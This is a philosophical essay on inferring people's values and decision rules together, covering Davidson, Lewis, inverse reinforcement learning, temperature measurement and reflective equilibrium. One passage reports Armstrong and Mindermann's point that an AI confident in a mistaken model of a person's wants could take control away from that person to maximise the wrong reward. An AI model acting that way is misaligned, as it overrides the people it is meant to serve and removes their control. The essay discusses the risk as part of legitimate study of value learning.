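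Glenn Harrison and Don Ross defend a different approach, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They hold that economists can attribute preferences to people as the best interpretation of their behaviour, without supposing that a rational agent is hidden inside them. An economist can estimate which model best describes a person's choices about risk, then use that model to judge whether, for example, an insurance policy is good for that person. If the best model includes probability weighting, the evaluation keeps those weights.

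This approach uses the same theory to describe the person and to set the standard for advice, whereas Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed using separate theories. An economist who uses it can tell the woman that a particular purchase doesn't fit her usual attitude to risk, but can't say that the attitude itself is a mistake without a separate theory of how she ought to choose.

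## Can values and the decision rule be inferred together?

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker chose a measuring theory first and then used it to calculate utilities. An investigator could instead look for the combination of values and decision rule that best explains what a person does. If the evidence can determine both together, neither has to be known before the other, and the last step of the circularity objection fails.

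### Davidson's interpreter

We can't tell both what a person wants and what they believe from a single action, as in the case of Sam and the wasabi. Donald Davidson, who helped run the Stanford betting experiment, concluded that theorists have to assign beliefs and values together. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he described values and probabilities as "interrelated constructs of decision theory" and proposed treating the meanings of a person's words the same way.

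Davidson argues in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that an interpreter has to find preferences that are mostly consistent and that largely agree with the interpreter's own. When someone's preferences look circular, as Maurice's did, we suspect that they changed their mind between answers or that we described their options wrongly. The preferences have to agree with ours because we use our own sentences to identify what another person wants, and what those sentences mean depends on how they connect with everything else we believe and value. If a woman's supposed desire for health had nothing to do with avoiding pain or living longer, we would have no reason to call it a desire for health.

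Expecting agreement is an assumption about what people value. Davidson presumes that similar causes lead to similar evaluations in the interpreter and the other person, unless further evidence overrides this. He considers this presumption a necessary condition of correct interpretation, not an empirical claim. He also denies that it distorts the result, because we have no other idea of what people's beliefs and desires are "really" like to compare our interpretation against.

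Davidson had not always considered rationality necessary for interpretation. In his early experiments with Suppes, he assumed it for practical reasons, according to Lee (2010) in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*. The change affects what can count against the theory. When four of the nineteen Stanford subjects failed the checks, the experimenters could conclude that the theory did not fit them. An interpreter who considers consistency necessary must first ask whether the interpretation is wrong. Davidson does allow some inconsistency, as long as most of what the person thinks and wants is coherent.

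### Lewis's six principles

The philosopher David Lewis set out the constraints more fully in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He answers with six principles drawn from our common-sense understanding of people.

| Principle | What it requires | Does it assume anything about Karl's values? |
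|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to by our standards, allowing for his evidence and upbringing | Yes. His basic values are roughly ours |
| Rationalization | What Karl does has the highest expected utility, given his beliefs and desires | It assumes no particular values, but it does assume a decision rule |
| Truthfulness | Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully | Yes. He wants not to say "lion" unless a lion is there |
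| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules give the meanings of his sentences | No |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes | No |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or ours | No |

Charity allows Karl's desires to differ from ours. Lewis suggests that there must be some system of basic values that gives roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. If Karl avoids a medicine we would take, we should first consider whether he thinks it is poison. The match is only approximate because Karl's upbringing may also have changed his basic values, for example by teaching him to like raw eel.

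Lewis therefore infers beliefs and desires together, but he fixes the decision rule in advance. He thinks decision theory just organises platitudes about belief, desire and choice that everyone already accepts, so using it doesn't bring a specialised scientific theory into common sense. But those platitudes don't seem precise enough to support expected utility theory over its rivals. Everyone may agree that people usually do what they think will get them what they want, and still disagree about whether the woman's answer of 70% means £50 is worth 0.70 or 0.49 to her.

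Lewis accepts that Karl's desires may be partly indeterminate when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He doesn't accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. This makes his view hard to refute, but also means that the six principles may not be enough.

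Lewis added a constraint in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). Karl's attitudes are those assigned to him by the scheme that works best for his kind, even if another scheme would fit Karl better on his own. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. We say that the calculator has a certain number in its memory because the same physical state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that normally plays the role of that desire in human beings, although it doesn't play that role in him. If so, even a complete record of Karl's behaviour would not be enough to identify his values.

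### Is decision theory enough of a constraint?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that existing decision theories cannot support interpretation of this kind. Each has at least one of three faults: it leaves several incompatible interpretations open, requires more consistency than ordinary people have, or requires information about the person's mind that the interpreter does not yet have.

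In Jeffrey's theory, on which both Davidson and Lewis relied, a person's preferences don't always determine which of two possibilities she considers more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine Karla, who considers two possibilities: that it snows in London and she has a successful career, and that it snows in Copenhagen and she has a successful career. Suppose she gives the London possibility a probability of 0.30 and a desirability of 1, and the Copenhagen one a probability of 0.35 and a desirability of 0.5. The transformation used for the woman waiting to hear about a job preserves all of Karla's preferences but changes the probabilities to 0.45 and about 0.44, which makes the London possibility the more likely one.

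Charity does not solve the problem, because to apply Lewis's principle, the interpreter must already know what evidence Karla has and how she responds to it. Snow is more common in Copenhagen, but the interpreter can only presume that Karla knows this. Interpreters with different desires and beliefs would also interpret her charitably in different ways. A better description of how people choose would not solve the problem either. Prospect theory can be used to infer the weights people give to chances, but it does not fully determine the beliefs behind them. It also assumes that people simplify a decision before making it, in ways their preferences do not reveal.

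Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about which possibility Karla considers more likely. Davidson was more willing to accept indeterminacy, which he compared to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade. But the indeterminacy matters more here than his comparison suggests, because changing the temperature scale never changes what anyone should do, while the two accounts of the woman waiting to hear about a job led to different advice once an adviser corrected her beliefs.

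### Planners and rewards

Lewis kept the decision rule fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let it vary freely. They were interested in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what people want from what they do, usually so that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can act on it. The computer has to infer two things:

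- The **reward function** R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, which represents how much the person values it.
- The **planner** p is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. It includes all of the person's rationality and biases, so it plays the role of a decision theory.

A policy π specifies what a person does in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the investigator already knows the whole policy, so observing more of the person's behaviour cannot help.

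Take a man who always chooses tea when offered tea or coffee. At least three pairs fit his behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What the man is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 1 | 0 | He likes tea and acts rationally |
| Choose the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | He dislikes tea and always acts against his own interests |
| Choose tea, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | He has no preference |

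The planner that always chooses tea would also fit the man's behaviour if he loved coffee. In general, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the rewards. The competing interpretations of the £50 answer were easier to separate, because expected utility theory and probability weighting predicted different choices in other gambles, whereas the pairs in the table predict the same choices in every situation.

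This kind of ignorance can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an adviser does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss. If tea is worth 1 to the man and coffee −1, bringing him coffee instead of tea loses 2 units. Tossing a coin to decide what to bring reduces the largest expected loss to 1, but no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

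### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

Preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out strange pairs of values and decision rules. In one such pair, a man hates tea and constantly defeats his own purposes. That seems more complex than believing he likes tea, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that the strange pairs are among the simplest when complexity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair.

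The proof relies on how easy it is to convert one pair into another.

1. Take any pair that fits the policy. A short program can apply the planner to the reward function and recover the policy.
2. Another short program can turn the policy into a pair with no preferences. It uses a planner that follows the policy whatever the rewards are, and sets every reward to 0.
3. A similar program can turn the policy into a perfectly rational pair. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and uses a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the rewards and the planner gives a pair that is perfectly irrational.
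4. Each of these pairs is therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than the simplest pair that fits the policy. The number depends on the programming language, but not on how complicated the person is.

Reversing both the values and the decision rule also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged when we start with the pair we would consider correct. If a man wants to be healthy and pursues health imperfectly, his behaviour also fits someone who wants to be ill and makes the opposite mistakes, so that each choice that serves his health counts as an error. The two descriptions differ in complexity by at most a fixed number of bits.

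The theorem rules out a general argument that degenerate pairs must be much more complicated than the right one, but it doesn't prove that the right pair is more complicated than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and their pessimistic conclusion depends on that conjecture. One common way of favouring simplicity halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit of complexity, so a hypothesis that is ten bits simpler than another starts out about a thousand times as likely. If the right pair were also close to the minimum complexity, a small difference within the theorem's fixed limit could still make it much more likely than the degenerate pairs.

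They give several reasons for the conjecture. A reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include such differences for each person. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's problem, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one account therefore seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain. This is plausible, but examples cannot show that no short rule exists.

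Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if long computing times also count as complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but someone could then divide the complexity between the two by describing the man as having no preferences on weekdays and being perfectly rational at weekends.

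### How do people manage it?

People work out one another's values all the time and use their conclusions to predict what someone will do next. Different observers also often agree about a person's values. This looks like evidence that behaviour reveals values.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to human observers too. People who agree about someone's values must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern what people are likely to value and what counts as approximately rational. Successful predictions don't show that the assumptions are true, because every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour. An observer who thought the man hated tea and always acted against his interests would also correctly predict that he would choose tea.

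Lewis's principles are normative assumptions in this sense, and they exclude the strange pairs. Rationalization excludes the man who always chooses what he likes least. It doesn't clearly exclude the man with no preferences, because Lewis requires only that an action be one of the best available, and if every reward is 0, every action is. Charity excludes him, since most of us care about something. Charity also counts against the perfectly rational pair when we apply it to a whole life, because that pair implies that the person wanted every slip of the tongue and every missed train.

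An investigator who accepts such assumptions can learn something about values without first having a complete decision theory, but the assumptions have to restrict both the values and the decision rule. The sixth step of the circularity objection is therefore too strong, though its third step, that inferring values requires a rule linking them to evidence, still holds.

An investigator might avoid some assumptions by looking at how a person reaches decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she used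 the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. But we would have to know what each part of the program represented, and that is much harder to learn about a human brain.

Even an agent's complete program may not be enough to determine its values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then starts pressing another. The program is the same whether the switch changes what the agent wants, frees it to do what it wanted all along, or overrides what it wants, as forced brain surgery might.

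In the comments, a reader objected that a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and nobody asks what the pen values. Another suggestion in the discussion was that a reward function really applies to an agent if the agent predicts the results of its actions and picks the one with the highest score, as a chess computer does. This reasonable test excludes both the pen and the button-pressing agent, but it is itself an assumption about what having values involves. The essay's author replied that many human values are like the buttons, because they are swayed by influences that we are unsure are relevant.

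### Learning a person's biases

In practice, researchers consider only some of the possible planners. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the first methods for inferring rewards, published in 2000 and 2004, searched for rewards that would make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a method based on noisy rationality, which assumes that people make random mistakes and that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. If tea is worth one unit more than coffee, for instance, a person choosing between them picks tea about 73% of the time.

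Noisy rationality fits many choices better than perfect rationality does, but people also make systematic mistakes. Suppose a woman values a slice of cake at 6 and the benefits of eating fruit instead at 10, but she feels those benefits only the next day, and she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. At the counter, cake counts as 6 and fruit as 5, so with the usual noise she chooses cake 73% of the time. If she orders a day ahead, cake counts as 3 and fruit still counts as 5, so she chooses fruit 88% of the time.

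An investigator who sees only her choices at the counter, and assumes noisy rationality with no bias, will conclude that cake is worth 1 unit more to her than fruit. More data of the same kind will make the investigator more confident in that conclusion. Adding an equal number of orders placed a day ahead shifts the estimate to about 0.3 units in favour of fruit, but the true difference is 4 units.

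A better model estimates both the discount d on delayed benefits and the value f of fruit. Suppose other choices show that immediate cake is worth 6 to her. Her choices at the counter imply that 6 − df = 1, and her advance orders imply that df − 6d = 2. So d = 1/2 and f = 10. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used this general approach in 2015 to infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. In 2018, Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan extended it to mistakes that arise when people plan in stages.

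The calculation succeeds because it assumes that the value the woman places on cake, and the value she places on fruit, are each the same on both days. She could instead be unbiased and value cake more when it is in front of her. If cake is worth 1 unit more to her than fruit at the counter and 2 units less the day before, she will make the same choices, so observing her for longer won't settle whether a shop that hides its cakes is helping her or frustrating her.

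*Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a 2019 conference submission that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, tried to learn the planner without listing possible biases in advance. One version started from noisy rationality and adjusted the planner to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Another learned the planner from examples with known rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising start. Both still need more than behaviour, because the first assumes that people are nearly rational and the second requires some values to be known already.

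A comment on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposes a weaker assumption, that people learn from experience. A small child who is repeatedly offered a cupcake or a cricket may at first eat the cricket and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably take the cupcake and smile. We could infer that the child prefers something about choosing the cupcake, without assuming that the early choices were rational. This seems sensible for a child, but it assumes that behaviour changes towards what a person values. Addiction is an obvious problem, since someone may smoke more reliably as the years pass and still wish they had never started.

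Other researchers explain apparent biases as the best use of limited time and mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we could in theory use this approach to work out what kinds of planners to expect. They consider doing so extremely difficult in practice, and object that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Mistakes matter more if a system can also influence the people it is supposed to help. An advertisement that gets someone to buy a product may have informed or manipulated them, and the purchase alone doesn't show which. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine with a confident estimate of what an irrational person really wants could score best on that estimate by taking control away from the person. If its model of the woman at the cake counter were wrong, it would take control away from her to maximize the wrong reward.

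### Inferring values from other values

Most things people care about never affect their observed choices. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, so nobody could have learned this from his behaviour. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either. He proposes that an AI system could make such predictions by inferring some of a person's values from others.

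His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help. She doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might record vaccination itself as rewarding, much as the perfectly rational pair assigns a reward to whatever a person does. A system that made this mistake would keep recommending the vaccine even if Miriam turned out to be immune.

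De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome by adding its value for its own sake to the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 0 to Miriam and having it is worth −10. She believes the vaccine reduces her chance of catching it from 10% to 4%. The expected value is 0.04 × (−10) = −0.4 with the vaccine and −1 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 0.6 to her. An investigator who knows this value and Miriam's beliefs can also work backwards to infer that having the flu is worth −10.

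This inference assumes that people are instrumentally rational, in the sense that they value means according to the expected value of their effects. It also assumes that they count only what an outcome would cause. Careful people may be more likely to get vaccinated and also less likely to catch the flu for other reasons, but de Font-Reaulx's formula excludes that connection. His method therefore includes a causal version of expected utility theory.

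If Miriam instead weights chances by Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, a 10% chance counts as about 17% and a 4% chance as about 10%, so the reduction counts as slightly more than 7 percentage points instead of 6. An investigator who knew that being vaccinated was worth 0.6 to her would conclude that having the flu was worth about −8.2, not −10. De Font-Reaulx supports his assumption with studies in neuroscience that explain motivation by calculations of expected value. But such calculations could also use weighted chances.

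The scorpion prediction needs much less precision. Almost any plausible decision rule implies that someone who wants to avoid pain and injury will not want a scorpion in the bedroom. An investigator must still assume that Macron's cousin cares about health and believes scorpions are dangerous, which is close to Lewis's principle of charity. But for predictions like this, the investigator can know a good deal about a person's values without settling which decision theory is best.

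Inferring values from other values can also reveal when a value depends on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. An AI system that represented only how much the person valued smoking would miss this, while one that also represented their reasons could infer that they would stop valuing it if they knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the system should then help the person smoke.

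## Can the theory and the values be corrected in turn?

A rough decision theory is enough to identify some values, such as not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Those values might help improve the theory, and the improved theory might yield more precise values. If each round corrects mistakes in the last one, the circle is harmless, and an investigator doesn't need the strongest theory to start. Scientists faced a similar circle when they were learning to measure temperature.

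### Measuring temperature without a thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang calls their difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, because it concerns the law that links a quantity to its observable signs. NYU lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature* set it out in four steps.

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
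3. The inference needs a law that gives X for each value of Y.
4. Testing the law seems to require values of X as well as Y, but we have no values of X until we accept the law.

A thermometer maker could mark the fluid's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divide the space between into equal degrees. But when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. Anyone who trusts the mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands evenly with temperature.

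In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to choose the best fluid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts of water at the melting point of ice and at boiling point to mix to a temperature exactly halfway between, which was 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But he assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler, but nobody could find out who was right without a thermometer.

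Henri Victor Regnault's experiments, published in 1847, needed much less theory. He tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers disagreed depending on their glass, so that when an air thermometer read 350°C, one made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault used a mercury thermometer inside his apparatus to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes, but the tubes held so little air that the mercury thermometer's errors hardly affected the result.

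Regnault's test assumes that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation, which Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove. The test might also have been inconclusive, if every type of thermometer had failed or if several types had passed but disagreed with each other. Regnault also did not establish that air expands evenly, as the NYU notes on a later chapter point out.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Isaac (2019) recounts in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that people first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids swelled roughly in step with their sensations, and built devices that could show which of two things was hotter. The devices then corrected the sensations, showing, for example, that caves are warmer in summer even though they feel warmer in winter. Numbered scales came later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of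 Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang thinks this circle is not vicious, because each standard lets scientists test predictions more precisely and so improve the theory, which helps them build a more stable standard. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen adds that the process seems unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point free of presuppositions.

Chang denies that we can describe this progress as getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a thermometer with temperature itself. Isaac, however, takes agreement between methods based on different theories to show that the resulting figure reflects something in the world. For example, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jostling of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan's work on charged oil drops gave a similar figure, even though the jostling Perrin relied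 on only interfered with Millikan's measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that several inaccurate measurements can agree because they share a bias, and this applies to both cases.

### From degrees to utilities

The measurement of utility starts in the same way.

| | Temperature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | Melting ice is 0, boiling water is 100 | £0 is 0, £100 is 1 |
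| Visible sign | Height of a column of fluid | The chance of £100 that is as good as £50 |
| Assumed law | How the fluid expands | How the person weights chances |
| Rival readings of one case | 50, 44 and 26 | 0.70, 0.53 and 0.49 |
| Test that needs less theory | Do thermometers of one type agree? | Do different questions give the same utilities? |

De Luc's method closely resembles the standard gamble. He assumed that a half-and-half mixture of two lots of water has the average of their temperatures, and expected utility theory implies that a half-and-half gamble has the average of its prizes' utilities. Dalton's complaint about mixtures is therefore close to Buchak's about gambles.

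Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method is the counterpart of Regnault's approach. An investigator can check its results against one another without knowing how a person weights chances. Expected utility theory, when used for questions about one-in-three chances, is the counterpart of the mercury thermometer in Regnault's apparatus. People seem to give such chances a weight close to 1/3, so an investigator who rejects the theory can still use it for these questions without much error.

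### Two rounds with the £50

The woman who finds £50 as good as a 70% chance of £100 can show how a round would go.

1. The investigator starts with expected utility theory and records a utility of 0.70 for £50.
2. The theory predicts that she will prefer a 50% chance of £50, which scores 0.35, to a 30% chance of £100, which scores 0.30.
3. She chooses the 30% chance of £100.
4. The investigator adopts Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve instead.
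5. The original answer now gives £50 a utility of 0.53. The gambles score 0.22 and 0.32, so the revised theory fits her choice.

The revised theory also fails if her answer depends on whether the investigator varies the chance or the sure sum, as in an earlier example. Adding loss aversion then lowers the utility by 0.11, to 0.42. The first revision moved it by 0.17, so the changes are getting smaller, but two are too few to show that the process will settle.

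A colleague more attached to expected utility theory might have responded to her choice of the 30% chance by keeping the theory and counting her disappointment at ending up with nothing after turning down a sure £50. If this disappointment has a utility of −0.67, as in an earlier example, her original answer gives £50 a utility of 0.50. Neither gamble in step 2 involves turning down a sure £50, so they score 0.25 and 0.30. This revision therefore also fits her choice.

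Two advisers can start from the same answer, correct the same failed prediction and reach nearly the same figure, 0.53 or 0.50, yet give opposite advice. Suppose she can have £50 or a 60% chance of £100. An adviser who treats her weighting of chances as a bias will compare 0.60 with 0.53 and recommend the gamble. An adviser who treats her disappointment as a real cost will score the gamble at 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (−0.67) = 0.33, compare that with 0.50 and recommend the £50.

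More evidence could distinguish the two theories. If she has to choose between a 50% chance of £50 and a 20% chance of £100, the weighting theory predicts that she will take the 20% chance, which it scores at 0.26 against 0.22 for the other. The disappointment theory predicts that she will take the 50% chance, which it scores at 0.25 against 0.20. But whoever turns out to be wrong can revise again, and may again have several ways to do it.

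### What it takes to settle

The process can settle without correcting anything. Suppose the investigator accepts that £50 is worth 0.70 and uses this to work out how the woman weights a 70% chance. Her original answer implies a weight of 0.70, just as expected utility theory says. But an investigator who started with 0.53 would get a weight of 0.53 from the same answer. Each starting value produces a weight that agrees with it, so an investigator can correct a mistake in a new round only by including evidence that was not used in the previous one.

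The errors also have to shrink. Suppose the first figure is 0.20 too high, and each round leaves an error k times as large as the one before. If k is 1/2, the next errors are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. If k is 1.2, they are 0.24, 0.29 and 0.35, and the investigator would do better to stop at the first figure. Errors that never lead to a wrong prediction remain however many rounds there are. The two accounts of the woman waiting to hear about a job agree on all her preferences, so an investigator can't use her choices to decide between them.

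Even when these conditions hold, values may change while an investigator is measuring them. Suppose the investigator tells the woman that expected utility theory can't fit both her answer and her choice. She reconsiders and decides that £50 is only as good as a 55% chance of £100. The 50% chance of £50 now scores 0.275 and the 30% chance of £100 still scores 0.30, so the theory fits both. It fits because she changed her answer, not because anyone improved the theory. She may have corrected a mistake or given in to the investigator, and her new answer alone doesn't show which. By contrast, Regnault could repeat his comparisons without worrying that an earlier reading had changed how air expands.

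Observers of a thermometer can also agree on what they see. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* argues that most natural sciences can rely on this agreement when they link a hidden quantity to a visible one, and that psychology has more difficulty doing so. Everyone can see which gamble the woman took, but not whether she thought of getting nothing as £0 or as a loss of £50.

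*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2026) examines a direct attempt to apply the thermometer analogy to preferences. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give another. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. The philosopher Francesco Guala compared the ultimatum game to a portable thermometer that researchers can use in different cultures to measure how sensitive people are to social norms.

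Jiménez-Buedo accepts that a measure and the concept behind it can develop together, but doubts that this is happening with the two games. A well-known review combined hundreds of dictator-game results and called the amount given "generosity", without any theory of what generosity is. Other researchers use the same games to study sexism or political polarisation. Nobody can yet look back on a successful outcome, as Chang could with temperature. Utility is in a better position because decision theorists at least state axioms that give the numbers a meaning, though they disagree about the axioms.

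People may also disagree about which corrections are improvements. Scientists sometimes correct their measurements to fit a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Thomas Kuhn's example of Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions, which conflicted with some of the best measurements available. Chemists assumed the law was right, and this helped them improve their techniques. A defender of expected utility theory could similarly treat the woman's choice of the 30% chance as a mistake to correct, while a psychologist would treat it as evidence against the theory. Correcting either the choice or the theory would make the two fit. But the defender and the psychologist may want different things, whereas the chemists and their critics all wanted an accurate figure for the proportions.

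### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers use a similar method, called reflective equilibrium, to decide what we ought to do or believe. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, trace it to Nelson Goodman, who wrote in 1955 that we give up a rule of logic if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Goodman admitted this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous. John Rawls applied the method to justice, starting from considered judgements, which people make calmly and with confidence, and adjusting both them and his principles until they matched.

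Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate the method with Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She sets aside her belief that the American economy is unjust, because it might come from envy. A principle of maximising total well-being fits her support for taxing the rich but conflicts with her belief that hard work deserves a reward. A principle closer to Rawls's fits her beliefs better, but she still has to adjust several. For example, she used to think that taxes should provide everyone with a good life, and now thinks they should pay for education and healthcare.

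If the woman still prefers the simple gamble to the three-way one, she has to give up that preference, her original answer or independence. Reflective equilibrium could help her choose here too. She would look at other cases and at the arguments for independence, then keep whatever she is most confident of, so neither her values nor the decision theory has to come first.

A common objection is that false beliefs can fit together as well as true ones. Kauppinen and Hirvelä reply that considered judgements need some credibility of their own before fitting them together can increase it. That credibility is in doubt if the judgements depend on irrelevant factors, such as the order in which someone hears the cases. The woman's judgements about £50 have this problem, because her answer depends on whether the investigator varies the chance or the sure sum.

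Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that the method can also lead people to different conclusions even if they start with the same beliefs, because many versions don't specify whether to change a principle or a judgement when the two conflict. One person in the woman's position might give up independence while another gives up her preference for the simple gamble, and each could end with a coherent view.

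McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, objects that Rawls presented the method mainly as a way to describe people's moral outlook, and that describing an outlook doesn't show it is correct. This objection matters less for measurement than for advice. An orderly description of the woman's outlook is close to what she needs if she wants to know what she cares about, but it isn't enough to show whether her caution is rational.

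### Is a verdict a reason?

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, makes a more fundamental objection to the method. He argues that the verdict that I should choose A is not itself a reason to choose A. It means only that I have decisive reasons to choose A, so any justification has to come from those reasons. He imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino because playing feels right, and who then concludes that the winning outcomes must be likely, although their likelihood was supposed to justify playing.

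The same thing can happen with utilities. In DiGiovanni's version of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $5,000 you were going to give to a malaria charity. In return, the stranger will roll a trillion-sided die and turn the accessible universe into a utopia if it lands on seven. You know the stranger is telling the truth. Most people feel sure they shouldn't pay. A theorist can accommodate this feeling by capping utility, so that no utopia is worth a trillion times as much as what the donation would achieve. DiGiovanni considers this backwards, because utilities are supposed to represent how much we value outcomes. He thinks we should instead ask directly how much better a utopia would be than saving a life. For the same reason, he rejects the standard practice of deriving utilities from preferences.

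DiGiovanni doesn't object to using verdicts to discover reasons. If refusing to pay makes someone notice that they don't value utopias in proportion to their size, they can examine that thought on its merits. He objects only to the version of reflective equilibrium in which verdicts and principles justify each other directly.

One objection is that DiGiovanni's reasons need reasons too. He answers that some reasons may need no further support, even though they could be mistaken, or that reasons may support one another. His example of an acceptable justification is a friend who plays a dice game because its average payout is good, and who thinks it would be arbitrary to weight equally likely outcomes differently. But Buchak denies that this would be arbitrary. Her followers and her critics could each examine their reasons carefully and still disagree, so DiGiovanni's method does not settle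 which decision theory is right.

Another reply is that a strong verdict may reflect good reasons that a person cannot yet put into words. DiGiovanni thinks such a verdict is weak evidence once someone has thought hard about the problem. We often find the easily stated reasons behind our verdicts soon after we meet a problem. We have much less experience of finding reasons that take years to express, so we can't tell how well our verdicts reflect them. He would change his mind if people kept good records of such verdicts and they turned out to be reliable.

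DiGiovanni's argument is more convincing for Pascal's mugging than for the £50. Nobody has experience of trading donations for utopias, but people often take small risks and find out how they feel afterwards. The woman's refusal of a 60% chance doesn't justify her caution, but it is evidence of what she wants. An investigator can use her verdicts as evidence about her values and still agree with DiGiovanni that verdicts don't show which decision theory is correct.

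### The value of refining one's values

If values can be corrected, it may be worth correcting them before making a decision. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a theorem to this effect in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They begin with an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. One person's gain seems to be the other's loss until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

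The model uses Jeffrey's theory, which treats acts as propositions. Refining an act A means distinguishing two ways of carrying it out, A₁ and A₂. Before she reflects, the person doesn't know what utilities u₁ and u₂ she will assign to them, or what probability q she will give to A₁ if she does A. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions:

- **Reflection principle.** Her present utility for A equals the average she expects after reflection, U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. She can't already expect A to look better or worse on the whole.
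- **Refinement uncertainty.** She thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

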